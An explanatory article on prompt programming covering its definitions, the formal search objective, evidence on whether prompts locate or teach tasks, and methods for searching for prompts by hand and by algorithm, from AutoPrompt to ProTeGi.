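# Prompt programming: searching for the prompt that makes a language model do a task

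## What prompt programming means and what it covers

Prompt programming is the practice of getting a language model to do a task by changing the text that goes into it, while leaving the model itself alone. A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how probable every possible next token is, a token being a word or a fragment of a word. It picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the calculation again on the longer text until the output is complete. Mei, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Context Engineering for Large Language Models*, write the probability of a whole output $Y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ as a product over its tokens:

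$$P_\theta(Y \mid C) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, C)$$

Here $C$ is the text present at the start, $y_{<t}$ is the tokens produced before step $t$, and $\theta$ is the weights, the numbers inside the model that training sets. Someone who wants different behaviour can change $\theta$ through fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular task, or change $C$, which is prompt programming.

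The text $C$, called the prompt, is everything the model receives before it produces its output: instructions, solved examples and the input itself. Some early papers used the word more narrowly. *The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the prompting literature, cites the 2020 paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3 as an example. In that paper's terms, only the word "llama" in "Translate English to French: llama" is the prompt, and the rest is a "task description". Newer papers call the whole string the prompt.

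People usually write a prompt template, a reusable text with a slot for each new input. In "Classify the tweet as positive or negative: {TWEET}", for example, ordinary code replaces {TWEET} with each tweet. Templates in working software tend to be messier. *Prompting in the Wild* (2024), a study of prompts in open-source code, reproduces one from the pyspark-ai project. It has slots for a user's query, a list of Google results and the names of data columns, and it ends with an instruction that the answer must contain only a link.

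A prompt with no solved examples is zero-shot, and one with a small number is few-shot. Examples alone can be enough to specify the task. Given "Night: Noche" and then "Morning:", a capable model will supply the Spanish word, although nothing in the prompt mentions translation.

The form a prompt should take depends on how the model was trained. The original GPT-3 was a base model, trained only to predict the next token in hundreds of gigabytes of human writing. Such a model continues documents, and carrying out a request is only one way a document might continue. Reynolds and McDonell (2021) explain in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* that the model's probabilities spread over all the ways that any writer might have continued the text. "Translate French to English:" followed by a French sentence can therefore lead to a second French sentence. With a base model, it helps to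 write a prompt that only the wanted answer could plausibly continue, such as a line with "French:" and the sentence to translate, followed by a line with only "English:".

Later models went through instruction tuning, further training that teaches a model to follow requests in ordinary language. *Prompts Are Programs Too! Understanding How Developers Build Software Containing Prompts* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) credits this step with making programming in natural language feasible and widespread. Instruction tuning changed the prompt writer's job from writing the opening of a document for the model to continue to describing a task.

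### Three early statements

OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside testers in June 2020 and at first gave them no way to fine-tune it, so the prompt was the part of the system they could work on. The writer Gwern Branwen, one of those testers, argued that year that writing prompts amounted to a new kind of programming, with the prompt as the program. Reynolds and McDonell credit Branwen with the most comprehensive survey of GPT-3's abilities at the time. They note that most other knowledge of the subject was still scattered across blogs and social media.

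Reynolds and McDonell's paper of February 2021, whose evidence came largely from one translation test, made two proposals that have lasted. The first was to treat prompt engineering as "programming in natural language", though they warned that natural language is far less determinate than any programming language. The second was to treat it as an inverse problem. A language model solves the forward problem of predicting how a given passage continues, while the prompt writer knows how the text should continue and must search for a passage that would lead there. Reynolds and McDonell had a human search in mind, and compared it to the art of persuasion, with its reliance on tone, implication and plausibility. They thought an exact theory of it was about as attainable as a complete physics of the observable world. They also suggested giving part of the work to the model, through "metaprompts"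 that lead it to write its own prompts.

*Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict*, a July 2021 survey by Liu, Jiang and colleagues, brought the idea into mainstream research on language processing. Until then, researchers usually fine-tuned a trained model for each task. Liu and colleagues saw a second procedure displacing fine-tuning, in which researchers rewrite the task until it resembles something the model already does. The drawback, they wrote, was the need for prompt engineering, which they defined as "finding the most appropriate prompt" for the model to solve the task. This definition treats prompt engineering as selecting the best of several candidate prompts rather than as a craft.

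### A film review, step by step

Liu and colleagues also supplied notation for prompting, and their running example is a film review. The input $x$ is "I love this movie." The output $y$ should be one of five labels, from very positive (++) to very negative.

A prompting function $f_{\text{prompt}}$ first turns the input $x$ into a prompt, $x' = f_{\text{prompt}}(x)$. It uses a template with a slot [X] for the input and a slot [Z] for the answer, such as "[X] Overall, it was a [Z] movie." If the input is "I love this movie.", the prompt is "I love this movie. Overall, it was a [Z] movie.", with [Z] still empty.

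Next comes a search over possible answers. The set of permitted answers, $\mathcal{Z}$, might be "excellent", "good", "OK", "bad" and "horrible". A second function, $f_{\text{fill}}(x', z)$, puts a candidate answer $z$ into the slot, and the model with weights $\theta$ computes how probable the finished sentence is:

$$\hat{z} = \operatorname*{search}_{z \in \mathcal{Z}} \; P\big(f_{\text{fill}}(x', z); \theta\big)$$

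The search can take the most probable candidate or sample among candidates in proportion to their probability. A last step maps the chosen word to a label. Several words can stand for one label, so "excellent" becomes ++, as would "fabulous" or "wonderful" if the set allowed them. A task such as translation doesn't need this step because the answer is already the output.

The template in this example is a cloze prompt because words follow the answer slot. Current models mostly take prefix prompts, in which the answer comes last. They also write freely instead of choosing from a short list, so separate code has to extract "positive" from "This phrase is positive". The three steps still apply, and the prompt still affects which task the model performs as well as how accurately it performs it. For example, with the template "[X] TL;DR: [Z]", the same model, with unchanged weights, summarizes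 the review.

### The search objective

The search in that equation runs over answers, with the template held fixed. Prompt programming is a search over the templates themselves, and for this Liu and colleagues had a definition in words but no formula. Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, wrote one down. They treated the instruction as a program, the model as a black-box computer that executes it, and the task of finding a good instruction as program synthesis, the older field in which software searches for a program that fits a specification. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Automatic Prompt Engineering*, give a more general version. In slightly simplified notation, the objective is

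$$p^{*} = \operatorname*{arg\,max}_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\, s\big(M(p(x)),\, y\big) \Big]$$

- $p$ is a prompt template, and $p(x)$ is the full prompt that results from putting the input $x$ into it.
- $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of templates under consideration. It may hold three hand-written candidates or every string up to some length.
- $D$ is the distribution of the task: the inputs that turn up, how often each kind turns up, and the right answer $y$ for each.
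- $M$ is the model with its weights fixed, so $M(p(x))$ is the output it produces.
- $s$ is the metric, the rule that turns an output into a score. For film reviews it could be 1 for the correct label and 0 otherwise.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is the expected value, the average score over inputs from $D$. If the model picks tokens at random, the average runs over that randomness too.
- $\arg\max$ returns the template that achieves the highest average, and $p^{*}$ is that template.

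Suppose a model labels 83% of reviews correctly with the prompt "[X] Overall, it was a [Z] movie." and 79% with "[X] The movie is [Z]." If those are the only two prompts in $\mathcal{P}$, the first is $p^{*}$, but only because it scores higher. "Most appropriate" has a meaning only for a given model, metric, distribution and amount of searching, and changing any of these can change which prompt is $p^{*}$.

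Developers discover that their prompts depend on the model $M$ when a supplier updates it, because unchanged prompts can stop working. In interviews from 2024, one developer told Liang and colleagues that a minor version change "broke almost everything" and forced the team to rewrite many prompts.

Zhou and colleagues tried two metrics for scoring instructions. One gives a point if the model's output matches the correct answer. The other takes the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer, which still separates two bad instructions when both score zero on the first. They also found that an instruction that does well in one setting may not do well in another. On three of 24 tasks, adding solved examples to the instruction that scored best zero-shot made the results worse. They suspected that the instruction had overfitted to the zero-shot setting. Selecting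 by few-shot accuracy instead did as well or slightly better on every task except one about rhymes. The reasoning still applies, though the numbers come from InstructGPT, an early instruction-tuned model.

Many tasks have no correct answer $y$ to compare the output with. *REprompt* (2026), a paper on prompts for software development, describes methods that rely on human preferences instead, and others in which a language model compares the outputs of two prompts and picks the better one. The objective has the same form, but the best prompt is now the one that a person or a language model judges to be best.

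Searchers have only a sample from the distribution $D$, so Li and colleagues write their objective as an average over a validation set, the examples used to choose among prompts. The prompt that scores best on this set may not do well on later inputs. Measuring that requires a test set of examples that played no part in the choice. The developer whose prompts broke with the version change also found that a prompt could seem really good until someone tried "a completely different set of inputs and it's just terrible".

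A search can also test only a few of the possible prompts, because the number of possible strings is unlimited and the only way to score a prompt is to run the model once per example. Comparing 20 candidates on 50 examples takes 1,000 rollouts. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a typical search. Its automatic optimizer had 100, 200 or 300 examples. It used half of them to find inputs on which the current prompt failed, and a language model proposed revisions based on those failures. It used the other half to choose among the revisions. The search stopped after at most three rounds, and the winning prompt was then run on a separate test set. Such a search returns the best of the few prompts it tried, which is unlikely to be $p^{*}$.

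The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compares the search for a prompt to neural architecture search, in which a program explores possible designs for a neural network and estimates how well each would perform. The comparison is apt, partly because estimating performance usually takes the most computation in both.

### The prompt as a piece of software

Software engineers use a different definition, which doesn't involve a best prompt. Liang and colleagues define a prompt program as a prompt that "accepts variable inputs", that a model can interpret to perform actions or generate output, and that runs inside an application or other code. They adapted this from a standard definition of a program as a collection of specifications that may take inputs and that a device can execute. Under their definition, even a bad prompt qualifies if it runs inside a shipped product, while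 a prompt that someone typed once doesn't, however good it is.

On this view, prompt programming is the branch of prompt engineering in which the same prompt must handle inputs its author has not seen. Reynolds and McDonell had used the two terms for the same activity. The difference seldom matters for questions about search, because calculating a prompt's average score requires many inputs anyway.

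Liang and colleagues interviewed 20 developers and compared their work with conventional programming. Conventional teams write requirements separately from the code that implements them, whereas a prompt both states what the software should do and is what runs. When a prompt fails, developers cannot pause execution and inspect it line by line, and many try changes more or less at random. Testing is also awkward because for many tasks it is hard to "quantify the concept of good", as one developer said.

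The search formula requires a given metric $s$ and a given distribution $D$, but the developers in these interviews had neither at the outset. One estimated that about 80% of the requirements had come from observing the model's behaviour. Others added features after noticing that the model could do something they had not planned for. In such projects the goal changes during the search, which the formula cannot express. The formula also leaves out what happens after the search. *Prompting in the Wild* points out that prompts, like other parts of a program, need continuing maintenance as functions change.

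A follow-up study, *Understanding Developer Information Needs for Software with Embedded Natural Language Prompts* (Liang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), gives some idea of how large a part selection plays. The researchers interviewed 16 developers, observed eight at work and surveyed 50, and used the results to list 50 things that developers need to know when they change a prompt. They then checked 72 tools against the list and found 16 of the needs unaddressed. One item on the list was which version of a prompt is best overall, which is the question that prompt search tries to answer. Every developer who rated this item said that help with it would be very or extremely useful. That result is somewhat inflated, because the survey asked about a specific need only when the respondent had already marked the wider task as frequent or helpful.

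They also ask many other questions. Ninety per cent wanted help judging how representative their examples were, but none of the 72 tools provided it. Among those who rated the item, 92% often needed to know which other parts of a prompt were related to the part they were editing, and 81% often needed to know the reason for an earlier change. None of the tools met those needs either. A search procedure returns a prompt and a score, and neither explains why a given sentence is in the prompt.

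The software definition is also incomplete, because it gives no criterion for preferring one prompt to another. One developer in the 2024 interviews complained that there were no standards for a good or bad prompt, only the habit of adding a word and hoping for improvement. A metric and a validation set provide such a standard. The two definitions overlap, since someone has to specify the task before a search can begin and repeat the search when the model changes. *REprompt* combines them by generating prompts with requirements engineering, the discipline of working out what software should do.

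### Where the subject ends

A soft prompt is a sequence of learned vectors, in the numerical form that a model converts text into, placed before the input. The model's weights stay fixed and the objective is the same as for text prompts, so Li and colleagues count soft prompts as one region of the prompt space, alongside ordinary text and mixtures of the two. Schulhoff and colleagues leave them out, which is also defensible. The vectors need not correspond to any words, so nobody can read them or type them into a chat window, and neither Branwen nor Reynolds and McDonell would have recognised them as writing. Finding them also normally requires access to the model's internal calculations, which companies that sell access to a model may not provide.

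Context engineering lies on another border. The term became prominent in 2025, and it refers to choosing everything that enters the model's input, including documents that a search engine has retrieved, descriptions of tools the model can call, the results of those calls, and notes from earlier sessions. Mei and colleagues write the input as $C = \mathcal{A}(c_1, c_2, \dots, c_n)$, where the $c_i$ are such components and $\mathcal{A}$ is a function that assembles them. Their objective then looks for the best set of functions for retrieving, selecting and assembling, subject to a limit on the total length:

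$$\mathcal{F}^{*} = \operatorname*{arg\,max}_{\mathcal{F}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mathcal{T}}\Big[\text{Reward}\big(P_\theta(Y \mid C_{\mathcal{F}}(\tau)),\, Y^{*}_{\tau}\big)\Big], \qquad |C| \le L_{\max}$$

In this formula $\tau$ is one instance of a task from the distribution $\mathcal{T}$, $C_{\mathcal{F}}(\tau)$ is the input that the functions $\mathcal{F}$ build for it, and $Y^{*}_{\tau}$ is the ideal output. This is the same objective as for prompts, written in different symbols and with a larger search space. Mei and colleagues draw a sharper contrast, describing prompt engineering as work on a static string that aims to maximise the probability of the output given the prompt. This description is too narrow, because Li and colleagues already treat a prompt as a function of the input, and the pyspark-ai template inserted search results into its text at run time in 2024. The stated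 aim also matches only one of the two metrics that Zhou and colleagues tried, and only if "the output" means the correct answer.

Context engineering does differ from prompt engineering in when the work happens. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a 2025 post by Anthropic's engineers, contrasts the discrete task of writing a prompt with choosing what to include each time a system calls the model. An agent, a model that uses tools in a loop, accumulates material with every step, and someone or something must decide what to keep. A template written in advance can't settle that by itself, although it is also possible to search for good rules for deciding. Zhou and colleagues excluded from prompt engineering any prompt that chains several model calls or gives the model tools, though few people would exclude those now.

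The most common use of language models is typing a request into a chat window. Liang and colleagues do not count this as prompt programming when the request serves one occasion, such as asking ChatGPT about a particular error message. The search definition also excludes it, but for a different reason. A person who rewords a question until the answer looks right is searching, using their own judgment as the metric, but has only one input, with no distribution to average over and no template to keep. The fixed instructions behind a chat product do count as prompt programming, because they stay in place while the users' messages vary. Liang and colleagues count over 3 million custom versions of ChatGPT by January 2024, each with a prompt that has to work on messages its author never saw.

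## How a prompt directs a model whose weights do not change

In the notation of the search objective, a template $p$ and a model $M$ with fixed weights together define a function of the input alone:

$$g_p(x) = M(p(x))$$

Changing the template changes $g_p$ but not $M$. Similarly, the function $f(a, x) = x^a$ squares $x$ when $a$ is 2 and cubes it when $a$ is 3, without any change to $f$ itself.

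Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that converts each token into a list of numbers and then revises those lists in a series of layers. In each layer, a step called attention updates the list at each position with information from earlier positions. The tokens and the weights together determine how much information comes from each position. After the last layer, the list at the final position determines the probabilities for the next token. These probabilities are therefore different when "English:" follows a French sentence than when it follows a list of school subjects. Each new token joins the context, so an English first word makes an English second word more likely. The weights stay the same throughout, so the next request starts from the same model.

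The prompt doesn't always override what training put into the weights. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) gives an example with invented names. The prompt stated that Trrrrqe lives in Kjheergg and then asked where Trrrrqe lives. A base model put almost all its probability on Kjheergg, but a fine-tuned version put almost all of it on Qtbnaaa, a city the prompt never mentioned.

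### Locating a task or learning one

Researchers disagree about what the model gains from a prompt. Reynolds and McDonell argued that GPT-3 was often not learning anything from the examples in its prompts. The examples served for task location, meaning that they picked out a behaviour the model had already learned in training. A common way to formalise this idea treats the training text as a mixture of tasks:

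$$P(y \mid D, x) = \sum_{\tau} P(y \mid x, \tau)\, P(\tau \mid D, x)$$

Here $D$ is the instructions or examples in the prompt, $x$ is the new input, and $\tau$ ranges over the tasks the model learned in training. Training fixes $P(y \mid x, \tau)$, which describes how the model performs task $\tau$. The prompt changes only $P(\tau \mid D, x)$, the probability that $\tau$ is the task at hand.

Suppose a model's translations score 35 points on some metric, and anything else it writes scores zero. If a vague prompt makes it translate 40% of the time, the average score is 14. A prompt that makes it translate 99% of the time raises the average to almost 35, although the model is no better at translating.

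The rival account is that the model infers from the examples something that training did not supply. This is in-context learning in a strong sense, though many researchers use the term for any prompt with solved examples, whatever happens inside the model. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) summarises some theories of this kind, which hold that a model processing its examples is in effect training a smaller model inside itself.

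In *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) proved that, under mild assumptions, a model trained on a mixture of hidden tasks can pick up those tasks efficiently from examples in a prompt. They concluded that the process is more about identifying a task than learning it, which is close to the task-location view. But this result depends largely on the premise that the tasks are in the training mixture from the start.

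### The French-to-English test

Reynolds and McDonell's evidence was a translation test on two of OpenAI's GPT-3 models, Babbage and Curie. They scored the translations from 0 to 100 with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. OpenAI had reported that scores rose with the number of examples in the prompt, and a common interpretation was that the model learned from them. Reynolds and McDonell reran OpenAI's prompt format and tried two of their own. The "simple colon" prompt is just the "French:" and "English:" layout. The "master translator" prompt gives the French phrase and continues, "The masterful French translator flawlessly translates the phrase into English:".

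| Prompt | Examples | Babbage | Curie |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's format, published scores | 0 | 15.5 | 22.4 |
| | 1 | 31.6 | 31.4 |
| | 64 | 36.4 | 38.3 |
| OpenAI's format, rerun | 0 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| | 1 | 21.8 | 24.1 |
| | 10 | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Simple colon | 0 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| | 1 | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| | 10 | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| Master translator | 0 | 26.5 | 32.9 |

On Curie, the larger model, the colon prompt scored 33.3 with no examples, while a rerun of OpenAI's format with ten examples scored 27.9. Rewording alone raised the zero-shot score by 14.6 points, and adding ten examples to the reworded prompt raised the score by another 0.1. On Babbage, the 10-shot rerun scored 25.1 and the colon prompt 23.5, but the master translator prompt beat both. OpenAI's published 64-shot scores were higher than any of these.

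Those published scores may not be a fair comparison. OpenAI had not disclosed the sizes of Babbage and Curie, so Reynolds and McDonell inferred that they were the models with 6.7 and 13 billion weights in OpenAI's paper, but Pan and colleagues later listed them at 1.3 and 6.7 billion. If the later figures are right, the published scores come from larger models than the reruns they are compared with.

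Translation shows that a low zero-shot score can be caused by the prompt. When OpenAI's zero-shot prompt failed, the model often wrote no translation at all, but instead another French sentence or a row of underscores, as if for a student to fill in. Reynolds and McDonell predicted that excluding these cases would narrow the gap between the 0-shot and 64-shot scores, but they did not run that analysis.

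The test cannot show that examples never teach a model anything. Ten sentence pairs are too few to teach French, so any ability the model showed had to come from its weights, and the result was bound to support the task-location account. A fair test of whether examples can teach a model needs a task that the model could not have seen in training.

### Four ways to ask for a translation

Reynolds and McDonell also described techniques for specifying a task. Their French sentence beginning "Mon corps est un transformateur de soi" can illustrate all of them. Direct specification names the task without giving a method or an example, as in "Translate French to English:". It works only if the model can already translate, in which case these four words replace a list of sentence pairs, however long.

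Demonstration puts solved examples before the sentence to be translated. It suits tasks that are hard to describe, such as a translation in an unusual layout with doubtful words marked. But the model may treat the examples and the new input as one continuous text. Reynolds and McDonell blamed this when Curie's score fell from 33.3 to 27.6 after they added a single example to the colon prompt. They suggested adding text around the examples to show that they are separate cases.

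A proxy is a character or situation that implies the wanted behaviour. The masterful translator is one, because in most writing such a person translates fluently and accurately. Proxies are most useful for behaviour that would take paragraphs to describe. Reynolds and McDonell's examples include putting a moral question to Mahatma Gandhi, and writing the prompt as a conversation between a teacher and a student when the answers should be patient and thorough.

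The last technique is to rule out unwanted continuations, such as a second French sentence that a base model may write. A line break after the original sentence helps, but the passage to translate could still run over several lines. The phrase "this French sentence" and quotation marks also help, although a French passage can contain quoted dialogue. The colon and master translator prompts rule out these remaining continuations.

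Instruction tuning has made this last technique much less necessary, since a tuned model treats the text as a request to carry out. *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?* (Webson and Pavlick, 2021) gives early evidence from entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. With no examples in the prompt, every model tested, including the largest GPT-3, did barely better than chance, except for the instruction-tuned T0 family. Direct specification gained the most from instruction tuning. Prompt writers also have less reason to invent a translator just to get a translation, though a proxy can still convey a style. Demonstration remains useful for formats that are hard to describe. An ambiguous request can still produce an answer to the wrong question.

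### Whether the meaning of the prompt matters

If an instruction works by describing the task, a wrong description should make the model do the wrong task. To test this, Webson and Pavlick wrote more than 30 templates for entailment. Some described the task properly, with wording such as "Are we justified in saying that". Some were misleading, such as one that asked whether the text was sports news. Others contained an irrelevant remark about boiling bonito flakes, or added no words to the text.

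Their main result, that models learn as fast from irrelevant templates as from proper ones, mostly concerns models whose weights they were training. Two of their tests kept the weights fixed. The largest GPT-3, with 16 examples in the prompt, did about equally well with proper, misleading and irrelevant templates, and worse only with no template text. T0++, the T0 model with the most instruction tuning, was given no examples and scored 78% both with a proper instruction and with the template "Is that grammatically correct?" All the sentences were grammatical, so a model that judged grammar would have answered yes every time and scored 52.7%.

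Webson and Pavlick concluded that such models don't understand instructions in the way that people do. Their results more firmly support a narrower claim, that the instruction is only one of the clues to the task. The input is as much a part of the prompt as the instruction, and a pair of sentences on the same subject with a yes-or-no question attached already suggests entailment. The instruction did have some effect, since T0++ did significantly better on average with proper templates than with any other kind.

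In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested six language models on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. They put 16 solved examples in each prompt and replaced the correct labels with random ones, so a glowing film review might be labeled "negative". Performance usually fell by no more than 5 points, and by 2.6 on average for classification.

Other changes lowered performance more. Replacing the example inputs with random sentences from elsewhere lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted labels directly. The examples helped mainly by showing the kind of text to expect, the permitted answers and the layout, which a model needs to locate a task it has already learned.

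These are old models, but *Spurious Prompts* (Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar claim about newer ones. It searched for prompts that have nothing to do with the task and still improve the results. A language model wrote candidate prompts, a filter rejected any that contained words from a list for that task, and the model then wrote variations of the highest scorers. On Qwen3.5-27B, the largest of the four models tested, the winning prompts averaged 73.2% over seven benchmarks, compared with 60.1% for the best standard prompt and 68.0% for PromptWizard, an optimizer that can describe the task. On the three smaller models, the winning prompts scored slightly below the best alternative.

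There are two reasons to doubt that irrelevant text produced these gains. First, the experiments cut every answer off at 256 tokens, which penalises prompts that lead a model to reason at length, and many of the winning prompts tell the model to be brief. Second, many of the winning prompts are barely disguised descriptions of the task. For a multiple-choice science test, the winner on Qwen3.5-27B tells the model that it is sorting four tiles, only one of which fits the empty slot, and asks for that tile's letter. Batorski and colleagues found that their prompts were about as dissimilar to descriptions of the tasks as random text was, but their numerical measure of similarity can easily miss an analogy. Their mathematics prompts are better evidence that irrelevant text can help. One that asks for a description of a sea of liquid mercury scored 24.7% on the smallest model, compared with 20%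 for the best standard prompt.

Their test with gibberish helps separate the explanations. On the science test, prompts made mostly of meaningless strings brought Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy to 55.2%, about the same as readable prompts did. The strings still included scraps of English, such as an instruction to give only the option letter, so shorter answers may again be the cause. In getting the model to always choose option A, readable prompts about the "first breath" in a cave succeeded 99.7% of the time, a plain order to pick the first answer 92.2%, and gibberish only 56.7%. Accuracy can evidently improve for reasons unrelated to a prompt's meaning, but steering the model to a particular behaviour depended on meaning, even if an analogy conveyed it.

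### When examples teach something new

*In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026), a survey, distinguishes three things an example might do. When a robot is putting objects in their places, an example may tell it which of two familiar bins to use, give it a new combination of constraints it already handles, or establish a kind of rule that was absent from its training, such as which slot goes with which size. Only the third is learning in the full sense, and evidence for it is harder to find than for the other two.

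Pan and colleagues showed in 2023 that models can learn what labels mean from the examples in a prompt, as well as locate a task they already know. In one condition they gave the examples random labels, as Min and colleagues had. In another they removed all instructions and replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers, drawn afresh for each prompt, so that a model could work out what each number meant only from the inputs paired with it. Accuracy with arbitrary numbers rose with the size of the model and the number of examples, while accuracy with random labels hardly changed with either. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and the 66-billion-weight OPT model did as well with arbitrary numbers as with ordinary labels.

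This explains part of Min and colleagues' result, since most of their models were too small to make much use of the pairing of inputs with labels. The learning is still modest, because a model that can already tell praise from criticism only has to learn that praise is now labeled 1.

Pairing inputs with their correct labels matters far more when nothing else in the prompt indicates the task. In a controlled experiment with a transformer, *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers* (2026) reports 78.3% accuracy with correct labels and 49.6%, which is chance, with shuffled labels.

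*Beyond Prediction* (Liu, Wan and Liu, 2026) reports a harder test, using made-up rules about objects with seven or eight attributes, each low, medium or high. A rule might require two particular attributes to be high. The prompt contained 100 or 200 labelled objects, enough to leave only one possible rule. Four open models from 2024 and early 2025 classified new objects with 67% to 83% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. When asked to state the rule, the models never named exactly the right attributes and usually listed nearly all of them. Applying the stated rules gave only 50% to 63% accuracy.

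So the models extracted something from the examples, but apparently not the rule, because a model that had the rule could classify every object correctly. Judging new objects by their resemblance to the labelled ones might be enough to reach such scores. When the researchers supplied the right attributes and their permitted levels, the models usually found the right rule, but small errors in this information could undo the benefit. For rules that required any one of several conditions, Mistral-Small-24B went from 100% correct rules to 16% when the researchers added one wrong level to each attribute.

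How much a model can learn from a prompt also depends on its training. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that during training, a model's ability to recognise tasks competes with its ability to learn new ones, and that stronger competition goes with worse learning from examples in the prompt. Azizian and Hasan (2025), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, describe a related trade-off in which training data with many rare cases makes the selection of known tasks more robust but harms generalisation, especially when the prompt holds few examples.

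A prompt can also supply new knowledge by stating it. For *CL-bench*, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had experts write 500 contexts, containing material such as the laws of a fictional country or the manual of an invented programming language, and 1,899 tasks that depend on them. Without the context, a model solved under 1% of the tasks. With it, GPT-5.1, the best of ten models in February 2026, solved 23.7%. Those answers can't have come from the weights alone, so task location does not fully explain how prompts work. The ten models averaged 17.2% overall and 11.8% on the tasks that required finding laws in data or working within a simulated environment.

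Missing information doesn't explain the low scores. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 95.5% of the requirements it examined in *CL-bench* to the supplied text, and 71.6% were stated there explicitly. Twelve methods for helping models use such text brought only limited gains over putting the full text in the prompt.

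## How prompts are searched for, by hand and by algorithm

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of different prompts 20 tokens long is

$$50{,}000^{20} \approx 10^{94}$$

Each extra token multiplies the number of possible prompts by another 50,000, and many working prompts run to hundreds of tokens. Each trial also requires model calls. *BayesPO* (Zhou and Ou, 2026) gives these two reasons why the search is hard. It is also hard because text changes in whole tokens, so a prompt can't be improved the way training improves weights, by adjusting them slightly in the direction that raises the score.

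Nearly every method therefore uses some version of the same loop:

1. Propose one or more candidate prompts.
2. Run the model with each candidate on some examples.
3. Score the outputs with the metric.
4. Select the candidates to keep.
5. Repeat, starting from those, until the budget runs out.

A search can test only a small fraction of the possible prompts, so its success depends on proposing good ones. Much of the development of prompt optimizers has involved passing more information from the step that scores prompts back to the step that proposes them.

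### Searching by hand

A person searching by hand writes a draft, runs it on a few inputs, reads the wrong outputs, guesses what in the prompt caused them, and revises. Suppose a prompt asks for the delivery date in a customer's email, and the model answers "next Tuesday". The writer adds a rule that dates must include a day, month and year. The model then invents dates for emails that mention none, so the writer adds another rule. This is the same loop that a search algorithm runs, but the writer tests one prompt at a time on a small sample and may never write down the metric.

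The developers Liang and colleagues interviewed in 2024 often guessed at what to change in a prompt. Sharma and Henley (2026) suggest in *Modular Prompt Optimization* that guessing is common because it is often unclear which part of a prompt caused an error. Many prompts are long blocks of text that mix the model's role, background information, constraints and output format. A change that fixes one problem can also introduce another, and the prompt tends to grow with each round of changes.

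Someone searching by hand can also change the goal after seeing the outputs, as some of those developers did. The algorithms below use a fixed goal, but they can run hundreds of examples between edits and record every score.

### From swapping tokens to written criticism

AutoPrompt, published in 2020, searched for prompts one token at a time. It was designed for masked language models, which fill in a blank in a text instead of continuing it. It needs labelled examples, a template with several slots for extra tokens, and full access to the model's weights. Inside the model, each token $v$ has a vector $e_v$, and the program calculates how the log-probability of the correct answer $y$ would change if the vector in one slot moved slightly. This gives an estimate of the effect of replacing $v$ with any other token $w$:

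$$\Delta_w \approx (e_w - e_v)^{\top}\, \nabla_{e_v} \log P(y \mid x, p)$$

One such calculation ranks every token in the vocabulary as a replacement. The estimate is reliable only for small changes to a token's vector, and the vectors of different tokens may be far apart, so the program runs the model on the top few replacements before choosing one. The resulting string of tokens raises the score but may be unreadable, because the calculation doesn't take readability into account. The method also requires the model's weights, so it can't be used by someone whose only access is through a paid service that hides them.

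The 2022 paper by Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, which stated the search objective, avoided both problems with a method called APE (Automatic Prompt Engineer). APE needs only a few pairs of inputs and correct outputs. It puts them into a metaprompt, and a model uses this to write many candidate instructions that could have produced those outputs. The program then scores each candidate on examples and keeps the best one. Because a language model writes the candidates, nearly all of them are readable sentences about the task.

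Instructions found by APE can still describe the wrong task. Zhou and Ou reran APE with Qwen2.5-7B, using three example pairs to write instructions and three to score them. For the task of giving a word's second letter, the winning instruction included a stray remark about wanting the penultimate letter, and it scored 10% on the test set. For the task of choosing the larger of two animals, the winning instruction was to choose the more intelligent one, and it scored 51%.

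In its basic form, APE learns nothing from one candidate that would help it write the next. OPRO (Optimization by Prompting), from 2023, puts previous prompts and their scores into the metaprompt and asks for a better prompt. Pan, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-Level Prompt Optimization for Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, write out a step of this kind. In slightly adapted notation it is

$$p_{t+1} = \text{Update}(\mathcal{H}_t), \qquad \mathcal{H}_t = \{(p_1, s_1), \dots, (p_t, s_t)\}$$

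Here $s_t$ is the score of prompt $p_t$, and Update is a call to a language model. The model might infer from this history that prompts asking for short answers tend to score well. But a score of 62% doesn't show what went wrong in the other 38% of cases.

ProTeGi, also from 2023, supplies that information. It collects a batch $B$ of examples that the current prompt got wrong, asks a model to criticise the prompt in light of them, and then asks for a revision that answers the criticism:

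$$p' = \text{Update}\big(p, \{(x_i, y_i, \hat{y}_i)\}_{i \in B}\big)$$

where $\hat{y}_i$ is the model's wrong answer to input $x_i$. ProTeGi keeps several of the best prompts at each round, which is known as beam search. To save model calls, it scores candidates with a bandit method, which spends more examples on the candidates that look promising so far.

Researchers call the written criticism a "textual gradient" because it suggests a direction for the next edit. The term is only an analogy, since a true gradient gives the direction in which a score rises fastest, at least for small steps, while the criticism is a model's opinion and may be wrong. For example, TextGrad, a 2024 method that extends the idea to pipelines, did not improve Llama-3 8B's prompt in Sharma and Henley's tests on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects. The model scored 57.2% with the unoptimized prompt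 and 56.4% after TextGrad revised it.

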